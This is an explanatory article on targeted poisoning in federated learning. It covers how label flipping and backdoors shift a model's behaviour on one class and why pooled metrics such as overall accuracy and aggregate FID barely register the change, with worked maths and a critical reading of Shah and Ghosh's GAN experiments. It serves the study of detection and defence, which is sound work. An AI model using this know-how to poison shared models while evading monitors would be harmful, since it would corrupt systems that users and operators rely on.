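# Targeted poisoning that overall metrics miss in federated learning

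## What a federated server can see, and what targeted poisoning changes

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had in mind phones, whose photographs and typed messages are useful for training but often too private to upload. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) list current uses in *SoK*, including next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, personalisation of Apple's Siri, and credit rating for small enterprises at WeBank.

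Federated learning keeps training data off the server, so the operator can't check whether a client's photographs are labeled correctly. A client can poison the shared model by training on manipulated data or by tampering with the training itself. Some poisoning ruins the model for every user, while targeted poisoning changes how the model handles one class of input or one topic and leaves the rest nearly as it was. Whether an operator can notice such a narrow change depends on what the server receives in each round of training.

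### One round of FedAvg

FedAvg, short for federated averaging, is the rule that McMahan and colleagues proposed for combining the clients' work, and it is still the standard one. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a long survey of the field, divides a round of training into five steps:

1. The server selects some of the available clients, for example phones that are charging and on an unmetered connection.
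2. The selected clients download the current global model.
3. Each client trains the model on its own samples, often in several passes. Training shifts the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) so that the outputs fit the client's labels better.
4. The server collects the results and averages them.
5. The server adopts the average as the new global model.

Take a model with a single parameter, which stands at 1.00 when the round begins, and three clients:

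| Client | Samples | Parameter after local training | Update | Share of all samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1.60 | +0.60 | 0.1 |
| B | 300 | 1.20 | +0.20 | 0.3 |
| C | 600 | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.6 |

The update is the difference between the model a client returns and the model it received. FedAvg multiplies each returned model by the client's share of the samples and adds up the products:

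0.1 × 1.60 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 1.06

The new global parameter is 1.06. Client A moved the parameter six times as far as client C did, but C has six times the samples, so their contributions to the average cancel out (+0.06 and −0.06). Some accounts, including Gilbert's *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022), write FedAvg as a plain mean, which would give 1.23 here. How much influence an experiment's poisoned clients had therefore depends on which version it used. A real model has far more parameters (about 200,000 to 5 million in McMahan and colleagues' experiments), and the server does the same calculation for each.

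### What reaches the server

An operator can see at most four things: the clients' updates, the global model, scores on whatever data the operator holds, and figures that the clients report about themselves.

Individual updates are the most informative data a federated server can see, and the first it loses access to when privacy matters. Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, note that a server can inspect individual updates only without secure aggregation, a form of cryptography that reveals only the sum of the updates. Secure aggregation hides individual updates because they can leak the data used to compute them. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, give the example of a keyboard model with at least one parameter for each word in its vocabulary. That parameter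 changes only if the user typed the word, so anyone who reads the update can list the words the user typed.

Their remedy rests on masks that cancel. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one of the two adds to its message and the other subtracts. In the example above, each client first multiplies its update by its sample count, which gives 60, 60 and −60. Suppose A and B agree on 500, A and C on 200, and B and C on 900. Then A sends 60 + 500 − 200 = 360, B sends 60 − 500 + 900 = 460, and C sends −60 + 200 − 900 = −760. Each message alone is meaningless. Their sum is 60, which the server divides by the 1,000 samples to get +0.06, the same step as before. (The actual protocol draws the masks from a fixed range and lets the sums wrap around, so that a masked value looks uniformly random. It also has provisions for clients that drop out halfway.)

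Masking makes monitoring much harder. Three clients that each sent 20 would have produced the same 60, so the server can no longer tell that A and C pulled in opposite directions, and it cannot check one client against another. The masks also do not protect against bad training data. Bonawitz and colleagues assume that all clients follow the protocol, and their scheme does not test whether the number under a mask came from correct labels. Gilbert stresses that the privacy is also conditional, because a fully malicious server could fill a round with invented clients and so remove a real client's mask.

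In either case, the operator can still run the global model on any input or, if it is an image generator, ask it for pictures of any class. Judging the outputs is harder because it requires data for comparison, and the server described by Raj P V and colleagues has access to neither training data nor test data. An operator may collect a test set from elsewhere, but McMahan and colleagues warn that such substitutes can differ considerably from what clients hold. They note that people write chat messages in a different style from Wikipedia's, and that phone photographs are probably unlike typical pictures on Flickr. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* that many defences for federated models of linked data, such as citation networks, unrealistically assume a clean validation set. Laboratory experiments tend to obscure this difficulty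 because a researcher who splits a public benchmark among simulated clients still has the benchmark's labelled test set.

Clients can fill part of the gap by reporting their sample count, local loss (the average error that training tries to reduce) or local accuracy. The server has to take these reports on trust, and they can mislead even when nobody falsifies them. A client with relabelled pictures measures accuracy against the wrong labels, so a model that has learned those labels will score well.

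### Untargeted and targeted poisoning

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the term "availability poisoning" for attacks that degrade a model on all samples. The federated learning literature mostly calls them untargeted poisoning. Raj P V and colleagues give random label shuffling as an example. According to NIST, the usual performance metrics tend to reveal these attacks because the degradation is large, and an attacker who relies on wrong labels alone may need to poison a large percentage of the samples.

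Targeted poisoning attacks a model's behaviour on chosen inputs or classes and leaves the rest intact. NIST describes it as notoriously hard to defend against, and cites an impossibility result by Jagielski and colleagues for defending against attacks on a subpopulation, a group of samples that share some features. Three forms of targeted poisoning matter here.

In label flipping, a client relabels samples of a source class as a target class without changing the samples. For example, it might label its pictures of cats as dogs. Which class is harmed depends on the model. A classifier trained this way begins to call cats dogs, so it recognises fewer images of the source class. A generator produces pictures from labels, so a user who asks for a dog may get a cat, and the harm appears in the target class. A monitor that watches the wrong class could miss the change entirely.

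A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that misclassifies a stop sign with a particular sticker as a speed limit sign. The car classifies stop signs without the sticker correctly, so per-class scores on ordinary photographs would look normal, even for stop signs.

In a semantic backdoor, the trigger is a natural feature of the input that could occur in an unaltered photograph or sentence. NIST mentions face recognition systems that Wenger and colleagues poisoned using sunglasses and earrings as triggers. Methods that try to reconstruct a trigger from the trained model, or find traces of one inside it, generally assume a fixed pattern, and NIST expects semantic triggers to be harder to find this way.

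### Signals that pool the classes and signals that separate them

A label-agnostic metric is computed without separating results by class or condition. *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs* (Shah and Ghosh, 2026) applies the term to the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) when it is computed over a generator's whole output. FID compares the feature statistics of generated and real images, and lower values are better. A class-conditional metric is computed separately for each class. The most familiar example is recall, the share of a class's true members that the model labels correctly.

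Overall accuracy is the average of the per-class recalls, weighted by how common each class is in the test set, so a large drop in one class's recall can have little effect on it. Suppose a classifier has ten equally common classes and its recall for cats falls from 90% to 50%, while the other nine recalls stay the same. Overall accuracy falls by 4 points. With a hundred equally common classes, it falls by 0.4 points. An untargeted attack that lowered every class's recall by 40 points would lower overall accuracy by 40 points in both cases.

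A drop of 4 points, or 0.4, is harder to notice when the score already varies a lot between rounds. In one of their image experiments, McMahan and colleagues saw accuracy swing markedly from round to round when only one client took part in each, and averaging over more clients smoothed the curve. A smoother curve makes a small drop easier to see, but the operator still has to decide whether poisoning or ordinary variation caused it.

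The common signals sort as follows.

| Signal | What the monitor must hold | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy or mean loss | A labelled test set | Label-agnostic |
| Aggregate FID | Real images; class labels unnecessary | Label-agnostic |
| Size of an update, or distance between updates | Individual updates | Label-agnostic |
| Average of the losses or accuracies that clients report | The clients' reports | Label-agnostic |
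| Recall or precision per class | Enough correctly labelled examples of every class | Class-conditional |
| FID per class | Real images sorted by class | Class-conditional |
| Attack success rate | The attacked inputs, and the output the attacker wants | Conditional on the attack |

Precision, in the fifth row, is the share of the model's "dog" answers that are really dogs. For the flipped classifier above, dog precision and cat recall would both fall. A macro-average, the plain mean of the per-class recalls, is a borderline case because it is calculated from separate classes but reported as one number. With ten classes, a drop in one class's recall lowers the macro-average by only a tenth as much.

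The last row, attack success rate, differs from the others. It is the share of attacked inputs that receive the output the attacker wants, and researchers can compute it because they planted the attack themselves. An operator who does not know that sunglasses are the trigger has no reason to collect photographs of people wearing them. A high attack success rate in an experiment therefore measures how much harm there was to find, but is very little evidence of whether an operator would have found it.

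### Why an unusual client is weak evidence

Clients in federated learning don't all draw their data from the same source, so a server with little labelled data can't reliably find a poisoned update by looking for the one least like the others. McMahan and colleagues treat non-IID data (data that are not independent and identically distributed) as a defining property of federated learning, because one person's phone reflects that person's habits and is not a fair sample of the whole population. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) notes that clients can differ in their mix of labels, in the features of their inputs and in how much data they hold.

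A standard test shows how much honest clients can differ. McMahan and colleagues sorted 60,000 handwritten digits by label, cut them into 200 blocks of 300, and gave each of 100 clients two blocks, so that most clients had only two different digits. A client with only threes and eights has no zeros to train on, so its update will look quite unlike that of a client with zeros and ones. In one setting, their larger digit model needed 20 rounds to reach 99% accuracy when they shuffled the digits evenly among the clients, and 229 rounds with the two-digit split. Nguyen and colleagues explain more generally that skewed labels and differences between users give clients different objectives, so their updates point in different directions.

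When honest clients differ more from one another, a detector can flag more of them by mistake. Suppose 5 of 100 clients are malicious, and a rule for spotting unusual updates flags 80% of malicious clients and 10% of honest ones. On average, it flags 4 malicious clients and 9.5 honest ones, so about 70% of the flagged clients are honest. If the honest clients were more alike, and the rule flagged only 2% of them but the same 4 malicious clients, that share would fall to about a third.

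False accusations also harm the model. The client that looks strangest may be the only one with a rare class, an unusual handwriting or a minority dialect, and a server that drops its updates makes the model worse on those inputs. *Federated Learning* (2024), a survey of attacks and defences, calls it nearly impossible to tell adversarial clients from "distinct but valuable participants" under such data. That may be too strong for every setting, since much depends on how skewed the clients' data are and what else the server holds. Still, an odd update is weak evidence of an attack unless some other signal supports it. The server can also miss an attacker, because a client with one relabelled class has otherwise ordinary data and its update may not stand out in size or direction.

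Researchers have planted targeted changes in image generators, language models, and classifiers of sketches, clothing and network traffic, and recorded how the available signals responded. In each case, an operator would need to know which signals move when one class or one kind of input changes its meaning, how much they move, and what a monitor must have to detect the change.

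## A federated image generator: why relabelled data barely moves the detection signal

Image generators are a convenient first case because Shah and Ghosh derived a formula for how label flipping affects them. They studied conditional generative adversarial networks (GANs) that clients train together by FedAvg. A GAN is a pair of models trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator learns to tell these from real images. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator scores as real. In a conditional GAN, both models also receive a label, so the discriminator learns to judge the image and its label as a pair.

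In Shah and Ghosh's version, the discriminator scores an image x with label y as follows:

D(x, y) = h(x)ᵀe(y) + b(x)

The term b(x) depends on the image alone, and the product h(x)ᵀe(y) rises when the image's features fit the label. A cat photograph that a client has relabelled as a dog is still a genuine photograph, so it doesn't distort what b(x) learns about real images. But it trains the discriminator to accept cat features under the label "dog", and the generator can then score well by producing some cats when asked for dogs.

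We can estimate how many cats the generator produces from a result on wrong labels in ordinary, centralised training. In *Robustness of Conditional GANs to Noisy Labels*, Thekumparampil, Khetan and colleagues (2018) point out that with typical training objectives and flexible enough models, the optimal generator reproduces the labelling errors in its training data. If a tenth of the pictures labelled "dog" show cats, a tenth of the "dogs" it generates will be cats.

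### The poisoned class as a mixture

Suppose 50 clients hold 10,000 pictures in equal portions, with 1,000 pictures from each of ten classes, and five of the clients relabel all their cats as dogs. Those five hold 100 cats. The label "dog" now covers 1,000 dogs and 100 cats, so cats make up 9.1% of the class.

Shah and Ghosh's formula generalises this count. It uses five quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
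|---|---|---|
| α | Share of clients that are malicious | 0.1 |
| p | Probability that a malicious client relabels a source-class image | 1 |
| r | Weight of a relabelled image in local training, where an ordinary image has weight 1 | 1 |
| Π_s | Share of the source class (cats) in all the data | 0.1 |
| Π_t | Share of the target class (dogs) in all the data | 0.1 |

Multiplying the first four gives Δ = αprΠ_s, the amount of source-class data that moves into the target class, here 0.01. Write P_s and P_t for the distributions of real source and target images, that is, for how probable each possible image is within its class. The generator then learns this distribution for the target label:

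P̃_t = (Π_t P_t + Δ P_s) / (Π_t + Δ) = (1 − β) P_t + β P_s, where β = Δ / (Π_t + Δ)

The poisoning strength β is the share of the learned target class that comes from the source class. In the example it is 0.01/0.11 = 0.091. When the two classes are equally common, their shares cancel and β = αpr/(1 + αpr). Even if every client relabelled its cats, β would reach only 0.5 at ordinary weight (r = 1), because the correctly labelled dogs are still there. With r = 5, the other value that Shah and Ghosh tried, five malicious clients out of 50 give β = 0.33 and all 50 give 0.83.

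β is a calculation from the settings of the attack, and nobody measures it in the trained model. The formula treats FedAvg as if it trained one model on the pooled data. That would be exact if each client took a single step on all its data, but clients usually train for longer, and their models drift apart before the server averages them. The weight r is also less powerful than the formula implies. In Shah and Ghosh's algorithm a client divides its loss by the total weight of its samples, so extra weight on the relabelled cats comes at the expense of the client's other pictures. Counting this in the example with r = 5 lowers β from 0.33 to about 0.27. These gaps change how strong a given attack is, but they do not affect what follows, which takes β as given.

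### Two distances, one linear and one quadratic

To compare distributions, Shah and Ghosh use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)), summed over all images x

For an image x, the ratio P(x)/Q(x) is how many times more probable x is under P than under Q. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over images drawn from P. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and its value depends on which distribution comes first.

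Two such divergences matter here. KL(P_s‖P̃_t) compares real cats with what the generator produces for "dog". It shrinks as the attack succeeds, and Shah and Ghosh use the decrease as their measure of semantic damage. KL(P_t‖P̃_t) compares real dogs with the same output. It is the natural detection signal for an operator who knows what dogs should look like. For small β, Shah and Ghosh prove that

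KL(P_s‖P̃_t) = KL(P_s‖P_t) − β χ²(P_s‖P_t) + terms of order β²

KL(P_t‖P̃_t) = (β²/2) χ²(P_s‖P_t) + terms of order β³

Here χ²(P_s‖P_t) = Σ (P_s(x) − P_t(x))²/P_t(x) is another measure of how much the two classes differ. The damage is therefore proportional to β and the detection signal to β², so halving the attack's strength cuts the damage to about half and the signal to about a quarter.

Both proofs fit in a few lines. Let η(x) = P_s(x)/P_t(x) − 1, which is positive for images more typical of cats and negative for images more typical of dogs. The mixture is then P̃_t = P_t(1 + βη), and inserting it into the definition of KL gives

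KL(P_s‖P̃_t) = KL(P_s‖P_t) − Σ P_s ln(1 + βη)

KL(P_t‖P̃_t) = −Σ P_t ln(1 + βη)

The same logarithm appears in both lines, once averaged over cats and once over dogs. When βη is small, ln(1 + βη) is close to βη − β²η²/2, so the first-order term is β times the average of η. Over cats that average is Σ P_s²/P_t − 1, which equals χ²(P_s‖P_t). Over dogs it is

Σ P_t (P_s/P_t − 1) = Σ P_s − Σ P_t = 1 − 1 = 0

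The first-order term vanishes because the probabilities in any distribution add up to 1. The mixture can only make cat-like images more likely by making dog-like ones less likely, and these gains and losses cancel when averaged over dogs. Only the squared term remains, and the average of η² over dogs is again χ²(P_s‖P_t).

Shah and Ghosh give no numerical example, so the figures here are invented. Suppose that a monitor records one fact about each picture, whether the animal is outdoors or indoors, and that β is 0.1:

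| | Outdoors | Indoors |
|---|---|---|
| Real dogs, P_t | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Real cats, P_s | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Generated "dogs", P̃_t | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| η | −0.571 | +1.333 |

The average of η over dogs is 0.7 × (−0.571) + 0.3 × 1.333 = −0.4 + 0.4 = 0. The average over cats is 0.3 × (−0.571) + 0.7 × 1.333 = 0.762. *On the Detection of Mixture Distributions* (2016) gives a shortcut for two-outcome distributions that produces the same χ² by dividing the squared difference, 0.16, by 0.7 × 0.3.

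Computed exactly, the source divergence KL(P_s‖P̃_t) falls from 0.339 to 0.269, while the target deviation KL(P_t‖P̃_t) rises from zero to only 0.0036. The expansions predict 0.263 and 0.0038, which are close at this strength. But beyond β = 0.44, the linear formula without its higher-order terms would make the source divergence negative, which is impossible. Shah and Ghosh's experiments run up to β = 0.83, where the proofs no longer guarantee either pattern.

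Other divergences besides KL also show this quadratic growth. Sason proved a similar limit for f-divergences, a broad family that compares distributions through the ratio of their probabilities, and *Divergence Inequalities with Applications in Ergodic Theory* (2024) states the result and its conditions. For χ², the relation is exact, and *On f-Divergences* (2018) includes it as an identity: χ²(P̃_t‖P_t) = β² χ²(P_s‖P_t). The factor β² appears because the difference between P̃_t and P_t is β(P_s − P_t), and χ² squares it. An operator would therefore gain little by replacing KL with another smooth f-divergence.

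### How many images it takes to notice

A divergence of 0.0036 sounds negligible, but whether an operator can detect it depends on how many images the operator examines. A standard theorem of statistics, Stein's lemma, connects the two. Suppose a test must decide whether a set of n images came from P_t or from P̃_t, and may raise false alarms at some fixed rate. The probability that the best such test misses the poisoning then shrinks roughly as e^(−n × KL(P_t‖P̃_t)). For a 1% chance of missing it, n must be about

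ln(100)/0.0036 ≈ 1,300

This figure is rough because the lemma describes large samples and leaves out the extra images needed to keep false alarms rare. If the operator also wants a false alarm rate of at most 1%, the usual calculation for testing whether a share has dropped from 70% to 66% gives about 2,900 images.

The same calculation explains why the square appears. The drop in the share of outdoor pictures is proportional to β (0.4β, or 4 percentage points here), but an estimate of that share from n images has a random error of about 0.46/√n. If β halves, the operator has to halve the error too, which takes four times as many images. The operator therefore needs the same number of images whether the measure is linear or quadratic.

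The shift is therefore hard to detect, but not impossible. Generating a few thousand images is easy, but the calculation also assumes that the operator knows the true share of outdoor dogs is exactly 70%. An operator who estimates that share from 1,000 real dog pictures will typically be off by about 1.4 points, a third of the shift. Even without an attack, training is imperfect, so the generator might produce 66% outdoor dogs anyway. A deviation from the true class is evidence of poisoning only if it is larger than honest training usually produces.

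### When the classes do not overlap

The proofs approximate a logarithm by the first terms of its series, which is accurate only if βη is small for every image. Shah and Ghosh therefore assume that every image that can occur in the source class can also occur in the target class, and that the ratio P_s(x)/P_t(x) stays between two fixed positive bounds. These conditions seem rather demanding for many pairs of classes, though Shah and Ghosh call them mild. For example, a clear photograph of a cat's face is practically impossible among images correctly labelled as dogs.

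Consider the opposite extreme, in which no image could belong to both classes. Shah and Ghosh do not treat this case, but the definition of KL settles it at once. For any dog image P_s is zero, so the mixture gives it the probability (1 − β)P_t, and the ratio P_t/P̃_t is 1/(1 − β) for every dog. Hence

KL(P_t‖P̃_t) = −ln(1 − β) = β + β²/2 + …

The first-order term reappears here, and at β = 0.1 the deviation is 0.105, about 29 times as large as in the outdoor example. By Stein's lemma, detection now takes only 44 images. Each image has a 90% chance of showing a dog, so an operator who looks at 44 generated "dogs" will almost certainly find a cat, because the chance that all 44 show dogs is 0.9^44, or just under 1%.

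The table compares the two cases. The number of images is ln(100) divided by the target deviation.

| β | Target deviation, overlapping example | Images | Target deviation, no overlap | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0009 | 5,000 | 0.051 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 0.0036 | 1,300 | 0.105 | 44 |
| 0.2 | 0.0140 | 330 | 0.223 | 21 |
| 0.4 | 0.0534 | 86 | 0.511 | 9 |

The difference arises at β = 0, where the target deviation is zero, its lowest possible value. If the classes overlap, the mixture formula still gives a valid distribution for a slightly negative β (a class with slightly fewer cat-like images). The point β = 0 is then a minimum inside a smooth curve, so the curve must be flat there. If the classes don't overlap, a negative β would give cats a negative probability, so the curve starts at β = 0 and need not be flat there.

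*Local behavior of divergence*, a set of lecture notes, proves that the first-order term vanishes exactly when the source class has no probability on images that are impossible in the target class, so even a few such images restore a first-order signal. If a share q of the cat pictures could not pass for any dog, the target deviation is at least −ln(1 − qβ). With q = 0.1 and β = 0.1 that is 0.010, almost three times the 0.0036 of the outdoor example.

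Bounded ratios do not guarantee a weak signal either. Suppose the operator has a cat-versus-dog classifier that is right 99% of the time. It labels 1% of real dogs as cats, and 10.8% of the poisoned output at β = 0.1. No ratio exceeds 99, so Shah and Ghosh's conditions hold for the classifier's answers, yet the deviation is 0.079 and about 58 images suffice. Their quadratic formula would give 0.485, six times too much, because with ratios this large the expansion is accurate only for β well below 0.01.

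This example has the same generator and attack as the outdoor one, and only what the monitor records about each image has changed. Under the data-processing inequality, which also appears in *Divergence Inequalities with Applications in Ergodic Theory*, no processing of the images can increase the divergence between two distributions. A monitor that reduces each image to a crude feature can lose most of the signal, and the distributions of full images must diverge at least as much as the best feature shows.

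Whether the attacker escapes detection therefore depends on how subtle the shift is in the features the operator uses. Shah and Ghosh chose easily confused classes, relabelling handwritten 3s as 2s or 8s, and cats as dogs. Such pairs suit the theory better than cats and lorries would, but even digits are usually easy to tell apart, as the 99% accuracy of McMahan and colleagues' digit model suggests. The quadratic law describes a monitor with poor features, or an attack between nearly identical classes, better than it describes label flipping in general. The operator must first have a good classifier, though. DeVries, Romero and colleagues (2019) observe in *On the Evaluation of Conditional GANs* that checks of this kind need a pretrained model that covers the same concepts as the labels, and that one may not be available.

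### Why statistics of the whole output miss the change

All of this assumes that the monitor checks the target class separately. Many monitors pool the output for all labels, which makes relabelling much harder to detect, even if the classes have nothing in common.

Relabelling does not change the images, so the 50 clients train on the same 10,000 pictures before and after the attack, 1,000 of them cats. Any statistic computed only from the images therefore has the same value in both cases.

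FID is such a statistic. An image-recognition network called Inception v3 turns each image into a list of features, and FID compares the average m and the covariance matrix S of these features for real images with the corresponding m̂ and Ŝ for generated ones:

FID = ‖m − m̂‖² + Tr(S + Ŝ − 2(SŜ)^½)

The covariance matrix describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The formula does not use labels.

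DeVries and colleagues showed experimentally that FID can miss a mismatch between images and their conditions, the descriptions that go with them. They took 10,000 synthetic images of simple textured shapes and used a copy of the set in place of a generator's output. In the copy, they swapped the conditions for 30% of the samples, between pairs that differed in a single attribute such as size or position. The swapped images no longer fitted their descriptions, but the set of images and the set of descriptions were unchanged. FID stayed constant however large they made the mismatch.

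A poisoned generator's output depends on which labels the evaluator requests. If the evaluator requests labels as often as they occur in the relabelled training data, with 11% "dog" and 9% "cat", the generator returns 10% dogs and 10% cats, exactly as it would have without the attack. If the evaluator requests all ten labels equally often, the output shifts slightly, to 10.9% cats and 9.1% dogs.

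Its size follows from the definition of KL (Shah and Ghosh do not derive it). Take C classes that do not overlap and request each label equally often. Without the attack each class makes up 1/C of the output. With it, the source class makes up (1 + β)/C, the target class (1 − β)/C, and the rest are unchanged. The deviation of the whole output is therefore

(1/C) × [−ln(1 + β) − ln(1 − β)] = −ln(1 − β²)/C

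The first-order terms of the two logarithms, −β and +β, cancel. For β = 0.5 and C = 10, the overall deviation is 0.029, compared with 0.693 within the target class. For β = 0.1, it is 0.0010, compared with 0.105. By Stein's lemma, the operator would need about 4,600 images from the whole output to detect the change at β = 0.1, compared with 44 from the target class.

Shah and Ghosh explain the insensitivity of overall scores by dilution: one class out of C has changed, so averaging over all classes divides its deviation by C. That accounts for only part of the loss. At β = 0.1 and C = 10, dilution reduces the deviation from 0.105 to 0.0105. The further drop to 0.0010 occurs because pooling discards the labels. A cat is impossible among correctly labelled dogs, but it is an ordinary member of the whole output, so the pool supplies the overlap that the separate classes lack, and with it the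 flat start of the curve. (Overall accuracy of a classifier suffers from dilution alone, since it checks each answer against a label.)

A monitor can avoid the second loss without examining each class separately if it keeps each image paired with its label. DeVries and colleagues proposed the Fréchet Joint Distance for this purpose. It adds a numerical code for the label to each image's features and applies the FID formula to the combined list. If the label code has zero weight, the result is ordinary FID. In the example with β = 0.1, a test that made full use of the pairs would need about 440 images instead of 4,600. The Fréchet Joint Distance uses only averages and covariances, so it may need more than 440. It also needs real images with correct labels for comparison.

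In FID, the signal can shrink by more than a factor of C. Suppose the average features of the two classes are a distance d apart, and a clean generator matches the real averages. Relabelling moves the target class's average by βd but the overall average by only βd/C. FID's first term squares these distances, so it grows by β²d² within the class and by β²d²/C² overall, a hundredfold difference with ten classes. If the clean generator's overall average already differs from the real one, the extra cats can move it closer or further away.

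These calculations assume that every image the generator produces is as good as before. But Thekumparampil and colleagues found that conditional GANs trained on noisy labels also produce poorer images, which raises FID. Giving relabelled images extra weight also changes the effective training pool. The small rise in aggregate FID that Shah and Ghosh measured under attack may therefore come partly from worse images, not only from the surplus of the source class.

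## The same image generator: overall and per-class scores compared

To test their theory, Shah and Ghosh poisoned real generators and scored the images, both over all labels together and for the target label alone. In each run, 50 clients trained a conditional GAN by FedAvg. The number of malicious clients ranged from 0 to 50 in steps of five, and each of them relabelled every source-class image it held. There were three collections of images:

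- FEMNIST has handwritten characters in 62 classes, divided among the clients by writer. The malicious clients relabelled 3s as 2s.
- MNIST has handwritten digits, which Shah and Ghosh divided so that clients held different mixes of labels. Here 3s became 8s.
- CIFAR-10 has small colour photographs in ten classes, divided in the same way. Cats became dogs.

Each relabelled image counted once in local training in one version of the attack and five times in the other. The server averaged all 50 models in every round and ran no defence, so the experiments test what can be learned from a generator's scores but not whether the updates would have looked suspicious.

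### FID within a single class

The FID formula given earlier compares 2,048 features per image and can be applied to images from a single class. Comparing only real 2s with only images generated for the label "2" gives the FID of that class. Kaneko, Ushiku and Harada (2018) call this intra FID in *Label-Noise Robust Generative Adversarial Networks*.

With a single feature, the FID formula is (m − m̂)² + (s − ŝ)², where s and ŝ are the standard deviations for real and generated images. Suppose real 2s average 0 on this feature and real 3s average 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. If a third of the generated "2s" are really 3s, their average is 1 and their standard deviation rises to 1.732, because the output now contains two clusters. The FID for this class is 1² + 0.732² = 1.54. Across ten equally common classes, the same change moves the overall average by 0.1. If that average lies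 midway between the 2s and the 3s, the overall spread hardly changes, and the aggregate FID is about 0.01.

FID treats the two clusters as one broad cluster because it assumes normally distributed features. Borji (2021), in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, warns that this assumption might not hold in practice. The assumption does little harm here because the attack shifts both the average and the spread of the features.

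### Measured FID under attack

Shah and Ghosh report FID only for the version with fivefold weight. In the table, the "all" column gives the aggregate FID and the other columns give the FID of the target class.

| Malicious clients | β | FEMNIST, all | FEMNIST, "2" | MNIST, all | MNIST, "8" | CIFAR-10, all | CIFAR-10, "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 28.4 | 31.7 | 9.1 | 10.3 | 52.6 | 58.4 |
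| 5 | 0.333 | 28.6 | 47.2 | 9.2 | 18.6 | 52.9 | 84.1 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 28.8 | 56.1 | 9.3 | 23.0 | 53.4 | 98.7 |
| 20 | 0.667 | 29.1 | 64.8 | 9.5 | 27.4 | 54.1 | 113.5 |
| 50 | 0.833 | 30.1 | 89.4 | 10.0 | 39.8 | 56.0 | 149.2 |

With five malicious clients, target-class FID rose by 49% on FEMNIST, 81% on MNIST and 44% on CIFAR-10. Aggregate FID rose by about 1% or less on each dataset, so an operator who watched only that score would have seen almost no sign of the attack.

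The last row is much less realistic, because every client is malicious. No 3 in the training data is labeled correctly, so the generator has no examples for the label "3". The rows with five and ten malicious clients are better guides to an attack by a minority. An FID score for five malicious clients at ordinary weight, where β is only 0.091, would also have been useful.

Shah and Ghosh say that aggregate FID rises by less than 6% on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 even in the last row of the table, but on CIFAR-10 it rises by 6.5%. On MNIST, which they leave out of the claim, it rises by 9.9%. A larger problem is their explanation that aggregate FID rises less than the target-class score because the damage is diluted over all the classes. If that were the cause, the aggregate rise should be 1/62 of the target-class rise on FEMNIST and 1/10 on the other two datasets. In the last row the ratios are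 1/34 on FEMNIST, 1/33 on MNIST and 1/27 on CIFAR-10, so the number of classes seems to make little difference. On FEMNIST, something other than the 2s probably got worse too, perhaps the 3s that had lost their training examples.

Target-class FID grows close to linearly with β up to β = 0.667, although Shah and Ghosh describe the growth as roughly quadratic. When β doubles from 0.333 to 0.667 on FEMNIST, the increase over the clean score goes from 15.5 to 33.1 points, whereas a quadratic law would give 62. The increase also roughly doubles on the other two datasets. Kaneko and colleagues likewise found that, in centralised training, the intra FID of conditional GANs worsened linearly with the share of wrong labels.

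This may be because some features hardly vary within a class but differ by a distance d between classes. For such a feature, the shift in the mean adds β²d² to FID and the change in spread adds β(1 − β)d². The total, βd², is linear in β, as the KL divergence is at first when classes do not overlap. A weak attack then leaves a larger trace in the target class than the quadratic law predicts, which helps operators detect it.

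### Divergences that do not fit the theory

FID is not the quantity in Shah and Ghosh's proofs, so they also estimated the two KL divergences directly. For this they described each image by a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), a list of numbers that records the directions of its edges. Their estimator finds how far each image in one set is from its nearest neighbour in the other set, and how far from its nearest neighbour in its own. It averages the logarithm of the ratio and multiplies by the number of features. These are some of the results for FEMNIST:

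| Malicious clients | Weight | β | Source divergence, KL(P_s‖P̃_t) | Target deviation, KL(P_t‖P̃_t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 220.99 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.091 | 222.87 | 39.87 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.167 | 223.43 | 22.97 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.333 | 155.72 | 39.89 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.500 | 141.67 | 82.09 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.333 | 201.30 | 33.40 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.500 | 190.04 | 38.40 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.714 | 161.63 | 41.11 |
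| 50 | 5 | 0.833 | 108.68 | 79.82 |

Shah and Ghosh read these results as a linear fall in the source divergence and a quadratic rise in the target deviation. The linear fall is defensible as a rough trend, at least once the attack is strong, but the quadratic rise is not. With five malicious clients at ordinary weight, the target deviation jumps from 0.38 to 39.87, and with ten it drops to 22.97. Between β = 0.091 and β = 0.5, a quadratic rise would be 30-fold, but the deviation only doubles. The source divergence, which should fall as damage accumulates, rises slightly over the first ten malicious clients. On these figures, the detection signal appears well before the damage, the reverse of what the theory predicts.

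The jump may come from the choice of reference images. Shah and Ghosh describe their measurements as comparisons between the clean and the poisoned distributions. If they drew the images of real 2s from the clean generator, the value of 0.38 compares that generator with itself. Any second generator, even an unpoisoned one trained from a different random start, would then differ from it slightly and score higher. Scores for a second clean generator would show whether this explains the jump, but the tables include neither those scores nor error bars.

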